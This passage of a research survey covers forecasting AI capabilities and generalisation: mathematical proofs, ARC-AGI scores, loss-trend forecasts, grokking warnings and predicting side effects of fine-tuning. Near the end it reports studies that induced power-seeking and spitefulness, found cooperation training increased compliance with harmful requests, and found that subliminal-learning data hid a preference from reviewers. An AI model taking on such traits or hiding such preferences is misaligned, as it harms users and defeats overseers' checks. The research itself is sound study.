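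People were also making progress. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) describes how Dor Minzer and two doctoral students used a new code of their own to prove the 4-to-1 games conjecture, a weaker relative of the Unique Games Conjecture. They posted their 95-page proof on 14 September. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of OpenAI's proof had reached Minzer three days earlier. The model therefore probably did not rely on their preprint.

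Of the three results, this is the best evidence that a model can do more than recombine published methods, because the judgement comes from someone who knew exactly where earlier attempts had failed. But how far the new code differs from earlier ones will be clearer once mathematicians have rewritten the proof more readably.

The October release included solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that the model had been given about 4,000, so it made no reported progress on about nine in ten. It was mostly given a single prompt, which left little room for human hints. Luck cannot produce a long, correct proof as it can a correct multiple-choice answer, but trying thousands of problems makes it more likely that some will suit the model's particular strengths. These successes are therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a problem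 chosen in advance.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent can cope with unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules it must work out by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The same model produced both scores, so the software around a model can greatly affect its score.

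The scores that rose from under 1% to 70% in eight months come from different models, so the rise may not reflect a sudden leap. The models may differ in size, training data and training method, and developers could have trained the later ones on similar environments once the test was public. Ability could also have grown steadily across unreleased versions. To find a jump during training, researchers would have to give the same test, with the same setup, to closely spaced checkpoints of one model. Finding a leap within a single attempt would mean examining the agent's actions for the point where it starts following the right rule.

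### Whether a language model can invent a premise

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can generalise from data but cannot invent the premises of a new scientific theory. The paper distinguishes three kinds of inference: finding a rule in many examples (induction), working out what a rule implies (deduction), and inventing a cause or a new rule to explain something surprising (abduction). In Zahavy's view, language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that science requires.

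The main example is general relativity. When Einstein began working on the theory, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have supplied the theory's premises either, though Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive the rest from Einstein's assumptions. The crucial premise, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, came from imagining what a falling person would feel. Zahavy concludes that an AI system would need an interactive simulation of the physical world to make such a jump.

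The mathematical results do not refute this claim about physics, since all three work within accepted axioms. But Zahavy also says the need for an abductive jump is universal, though mathematics involves a different kind of simulation. Deduction can check the new code in the Unique Games proof, but no rule led from the conjecture to that code, and there was no large set of similar codes to generalise from. If inventing the code counts as abduction, then a language model can do it; otherwise, Zahavy needs to explain how inventing a construction differs from inventing a premise.

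ARC puzzles pose a similar problem for the argument. Zahavy says they require an abductive leap, because each gives only a few examples of a hidden rule. Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. But Zahavy adds that these puzzles lack the physical simulation Einstein used. The argument then depends heavily on Einstein's account of his own thinking, and one scientist's method does not rule out others.

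The point about prediction error is also weaker for a language model than for a system trained on astronomical measurements, because the model's training text can include physicists' discussions of conflicts between theories. Zahavy accepts that a model could plausibly notice such a conflict.

In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch also describes language models as inductive, because training derives general laws from text without hypotheses about language itself. But how a model learns need not limit what it does afterwards. The unit distance model proposed many constructions and worked through their consequences, which is much closer to forming and testing hypotheses.

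### Models that have read only old texts

A more direct test is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery itself. Michael Hla trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* Further training included reinforcement learning that required the model to reason about why 19th-century physics fails to explain experimental results such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

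This is weak evidence of discovery. The evaluation supplies the puzzling observation, which Zahavy would count as a large part of the work, and explaining why an old theory fails is easier than inventing its replacement. If the reward favours explanations that agree with modern physics, it can also give the model information that the old texts lack. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because 22 billion tokens is under 0.4% of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3.

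A newer model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1931. Willison notes that its developers repeat a question from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Talkie cannot be used to test this because its training text extends about 15 years beyond Einstein's discovery. Training text with the earlier cutoff would also need careful checks for later editions and modern prefaces, since one misdated physics book could reveal the theory.

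## Attempts to predict generalisation in advance

A prediction is better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards. Researchers predicted two of the results described earlier: ungrokking, and the disappearance of consistent grokking delays at larger primes. Both concerned small networks doing arithmetic.

In many other trials, which fall between forecast and explanation, researchers withhold a known result from their method and check how closely the method predicts it. This can be a fair test, provided they didn't use the result to choose the method's settings.

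### Forecasting an ability from models that lack it

If every existing model scores at chance on a test, researchers have no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, addressed this by fine-tuning the weak models on the task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear at a higher pretraining loss, and so in a weaker model, and more fine-tuning examples move that point further. They measured how the point moves with the number of examples and extended the trend back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

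They used two formulas:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Suppose α is 1 and scores start to rise at a loss of 2.4 with 5,000 examples and at 2.2 with 500. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers the threshold by 0.2, so the threshold should be 1.8 with five examples in a prompt. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.1 could make this forecast before any model had the ability.

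Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and used versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters to find the true thresholds. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, measured with natural logarithms. All four forecasts succeeded. They then left out the later checkpoints to find out how early a forecast would have worked. They measured this lead by dividing the training compute of the first model with the ability by that of the best model used for the forecast.

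| Test | Lead in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam-style questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

The larger models already existed, so their results were already known. Snell and colleagues also compared different formulas on these same four tests, which may make the one they kept look more accurate than it is. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and the lead of 3.9 is measured from the earlier success. A developer with a single forecast would not know whether it was one that succeeds or one that fails.

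They made one forecast about a model that did not exist. On APPS, a difficult programming test, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. They estimated that the threshold was at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion. A tolerance of 0.1 in loss can be generous, since at the same conversion rate it amounts to nearly a threefold difference in parameters. The difference would be less for smaller models, whose loss falls faster with size.

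Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had shown forecasts across a thousandfold increase in compute for abilities at which models already performed better than chance. Predicting when an ability will first appear is evidently much harder than predicting its growth.

### A break in the loss trend

To predict a date from a loss threshold, a forecaster also needs to know when models will reach that loss. The trend in pretraining loss at OpenAI changed in 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's pretraining losses and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for the evaluation group METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code.

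The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the old rate but takes under eight months at the new one. Anyone who had extended the 2025 trend to predict when models would gain an ability with a known loss threshold would have predicted a date much too late.

The two rates come from a line with one bend, fitted after the change, so they describe the acceleration but cannot show whether it will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the accumulated research progress then arrived around the time of the bend. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks other explanations should have to be shown to be better. If gw is right, some of the recent speed comes from catching up and may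 not continue.

Loss also covers only part of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Pretraining loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it would not reflect abilities the model acquires during reinforcement learning.

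### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

Forecasts can also use data from early in a training run. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the records of 144 language-model training runs. The network takes the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run, along with the language model's probabilities for individual tokens of test text, and forecasts accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run.

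The network's predictions of task accuracy were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy for each task, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the run's true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also about right, with 77.6% of results falling within ranges that should have contained 80%. Hu and colleagues argue that no simple family of curves fits every task, since some scores rise steadily, others level off and others fall.

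The network can have a small average error and still fail to predict a jump. Suppose accuracy stays at 25% for nine tenths of the forecast period and then rises to 45%. A forecast of 25% throughout misses the jump, but its average error is only 2 percentage points. Scoring the forecast date of each jump separately would better test whether the network can predict jumps.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can forecast training runs. They used 682 real runs and gave the models the first 20% of each curve with the run's settings, description and code. The models had to predict eight later points. The researchers scored them against a very simple forecast, which repeats the last observed value:

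skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value)

A skill of 0 means a prediction is no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it is perfect. For methods that use only the numbers, the table gives results from the curve fitter LC-PFN. The exception is reinforcement learning, where it gives the result of the best such method in the main comparison.

| Curve to forecast | Best language model | Curve fitting |
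|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs uploaded by the public, often with sparse records | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Progress of a single AI research agent | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The best language models had about a third of the simple forecast's error on loss curves. They had no detectable skill on the last task, which was to forecast the curve of an agent's best result so far. That curve has long flat stretches and sudden steps, and the models forecast gains that did not occur. This task is the most similar to forecasting a leap, although an agent's best result can improve suddenly without any new generalisation.

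Failing runs were also hard to spot. The best models ranked a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about three times in four, when the failure was two per cent of the training budget away. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, only one monitor caught at least half the failures, and it used the same quantity the researchers had used to label many of them.

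One experiment tested whether language models could predict the effect of a training change that the early part of the training curve did not show. The researchers trained 72 small models and, in half of them, froze the vectors for individual tokens after the observed part of training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both correctly predicted which model would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the measured 0.116. This is a good forecast, but all 36 pairs involved the same change. Predicting that freezing is harmful is enough to get every pair right, so the result is closer to one correct prediction than to 36.

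### An early sign of grokking

Forecasts based on loss or accuracy use a model's outputs, but researchers have also looked inside networks for early signs of generalisation. Golwala (2026) tested one such sign in *ILDR*. Unlike the progress measures for modular addition, it does not require analysing the finished network.

The signal uses the vectors a network produces just before its final layer. Golwala grouped held-out examples by their correct answers, then divided the average squared distance between the groups' centres by the average squared distance of examples from their group's centre. Suppose each vector is a single number. Two examples with the answer 5 are at 0 and 4, and two with the answer 8 are at 1 and 5. The centres are 2 and 3, so the ratio is 1/4. If training moves the first pair to 0 and 2 and the second to 3 and 5, the ratio rises to 9.

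An alarm went off when the ratio exceeded 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold using one preliminary seed and kept it fixed for the main experiments.

| Task | Runs | Step at which held-out accuracy passed 95% | Steps of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 8 | 4,200–5,900 | 500–1,300 |
| Division modulo 97 | 1 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Rearrangements of five objects | 1 | 20,200 | 14,800 |

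For multiplication, the warning came an average of 950 steps before the jump. The overall size of the weights, a more familiar signal, crossed its threshold an average of 450 steps after the jump. A signal based on slow changes in the gradients was sometimes early and sometimes thousands of steps late. On the rearrangement task, however, the size of the weights gave 12,600 steps of warning.

The alarm is a poor guide to when generalisation will happen, since the warning ranged from 9% to 73% of the time to generalise. It also cannot detect anything before step 3,000. More fundamentally, the ratio uses the correct answers to held-out examples. A network that groups unseen examples by their correct answers has already learned much of what it needs to generalise, so the alarm may detect a change in progress more than it predicts one. Comparing it with a simple alarm based on held-out loss, or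 on the first small rise in held-out accuracy, would show how much the ratio adds.

Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that most evidence for early warnings is retrospective. Researchers typically study a mechanism in the finished model, derive a signal from it and look for that signal in saved checkpoints. The survey raises the same objection to the local learning coefficient, which has matched known changes in retrospect but has not yet predicted one.

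That seems right for language models. Golwala's work is a partial exception, because the threshold was set first and some runs used the alarm live, changing the training settings as soon as it went off. But the work used small networks on tasks already known to produce grokking. The survey also describes Snell and colleagues' method as forecasting. The method could be used that way, but its successful tests were on models that already existed. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have posed the forecasting problem most explicitly for memorisation, by trying to predict which passages a model will store.

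### Two rules with the same loss

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not fully determine how a model behaves. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) explain why in their position paper *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*. Their example is a language whose only strings are "ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" and so on. Every string obeys two rules: it has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no "a" comes after a "b".

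Now give a model the prompt "abaa", which already breaks the second rule. One way to continue is to add b's until the numbers match, which gives "abaabb". Another is to count all the a's and write that many b's after the last one, which gives "abaabbb". On "aaa", both methods add "bbb", and for any prompt from the real language they agree:

| Prompt | Add b's until the numbers match | Write one b for every a after the last a |
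|---|---|---|
| aa | aabb | aabb |
| aaab | aaabbb | aaabbb |
| abaa | abaabb | abaabbb |

Average loss weights each prompt by how often it occurs. "Abaa" never occurs in this language, so it contributes nothing, and the two models have exactly the same loss. This kind of underdetermination is called non-identifiability, because even an unlimited supply of ordinary test data could not identify which model produced it.

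Few prompts are impossible in real text, but the problem remains when a prompt is very rare. If one prompt in a billion is of the unusual kind, and a model's loss on it is 10 higher than it should be, the average loss rises by only 0.00000001. In a related result, Reizinger and colleagues prove that, for one theoretical kind of training text, a model can come as close as desired to the right probabilities and still be unable to learn from examples in a prompt.

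They also trained small transformers on the language of a's and b's. On prompts that broke the second rule, the models still produced equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 seeds. Further training on helpful or harmful examples produced models with the same test loss but very different scores on these prompts.

Forecasting may still be possible, because the 43.7% suggests that transformers have an inductive bias towards preserving the first rule, but researchers have to measure such a bias separately. Snell and colleagues could use loss as a guide because their checkpoints came from similar models trained on the same text. They warn that the method might not transfer to a different architecture.

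### Predicting how a trained trait spreads

Researchers can test many forecasts with fine-tuning, since an experiment takes much less compute than pretraining. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. They induced each trait in four ways: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. They then measured how much every other trait changed.

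The experiment covered Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before instruction training), and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but it did not test every method on every model. The table shows how well different forecasts ranked the side effects of fine-tuning on examples. A correlation of 1 means the forecast ranked the effects in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking was no better than a random one.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
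|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given a description of the experiment | about 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The reverse effect, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

The best forecast requires running the experiment on another model first. This is useful if the other model takes less compute to train, but it could not have predicted the first case of emergent misalignment. Testing with system prompts is more practical because it involves no training, and its score of 0.58 is respectable for a test that takes so little compute.

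Claude's forecasts are the clearest case of prediction in advance, because Claude had no access to the results. The researchers tried several sets of instructions, some based on theories of how traits spread, and the forecasts' correlation with the results ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35. None of the theories clearly did better than Claude's own judgement. The three models were also poor at predicting their own changes, getting the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude.

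Some effects would have been hard to guess. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests, although human psychology suggests that cooperation would reduce such compliance. Training for virtue ethics, which concerns good character, increased spitefulness.

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of the disagreement between models could be due to chance. They also found that fine-tuning changed models in characteristic ways whatever the target trait, an effect they call drift. Part of the 0.71 may come from this drift, in which case the figure overstates how well one can predict the effect of fine-tuning for a particular trait.

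A correlation of 0.42 suggests that the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning makes a good deal of difference to the other traits that come with spitefulness. If training simply selected a spiteful character, as in the persona selection account, the method should make little difference to those traits.

### Estimating side effects without training

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the side effects of training from the training data and the original model alone. Some of their datasets were of the kind used in subliminal learning. Neither searching these for keywords nor asking GPT-4o to judge them revealed the hidden preference.

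Their method first runs the original model on the training examples and averages its internal vectors at the last token of each example. It then adds this average, h, to the model's own vectors, a, while the model answers test questions:

new vector = a + α × h

The number α sets the strength of the push. This is much like the steering vectors that can reproduce some effects of fine-tuning. On Qwen3-14B, the method took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with roughly 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning. The table shows how often the model named each favourite:

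| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted about three quarters of the increase for pandas but only 14% of the increase for Reagan. For New York City, it predicted an increase, but the preference fell. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also reduced the preference for New York City, to 0.8%, so the fall probably had little to do with the hidden preference in the data. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted 23.2% for pandas, but the actual figure was 63.4%.

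Increasing α, the strength of the added vector, does not fix the underestimates. In the Reagan experiment, the predicted rate peaked at about 21% when α was 2 and then fell, because larger values made the model produce repetitive nonsense. Adding one fixed vector probably cannot reproduce the effect of thousands of training updates that each respond to the model's current errors.

The method can also overestimate. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions with no safety content, Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.75% to 44.85%, but the predicted rate was 52.1%. Multiplying every prediction by the same factor would therefore not correct the errors.

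Some of these figures are also doubtful as predictions. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If they judged "best" by comparison with the fine-tuned model, they chose α using the result they were trying to predict. A fairer test would be to choose α on some datasets and use the same value on others.

### Facts a model almost knows

A simpler measurement can predict which facts a model will learn quickly. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the code numbers of medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times with random sampling and counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right.

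The model learned facts it already partly knew in an average of 2.9 passes over the data, compared with 11.4 for the others. At any given point in training, it was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a partly known fact as one of the others, after allowing for how common the fact's term and code were in medical sources. The researchers measured partial knowledge before training but fitted its relationship to learning afterwards, so testing that relationship as a forecast would require a new set of facts.

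They also withheld some codes for terms from another medical database. Of the 379 the model had initially got wrong, only 5.8% became correct at any point in 20 passes of fine-tuning, and these were more likely to be facts of which the model had latent knowledge. The codes are essentially arbitrary, so learning one gives little help in working out another. The successes were therefore probably facts the model had already partly stored, which fine-tuning made easier to retrieve.
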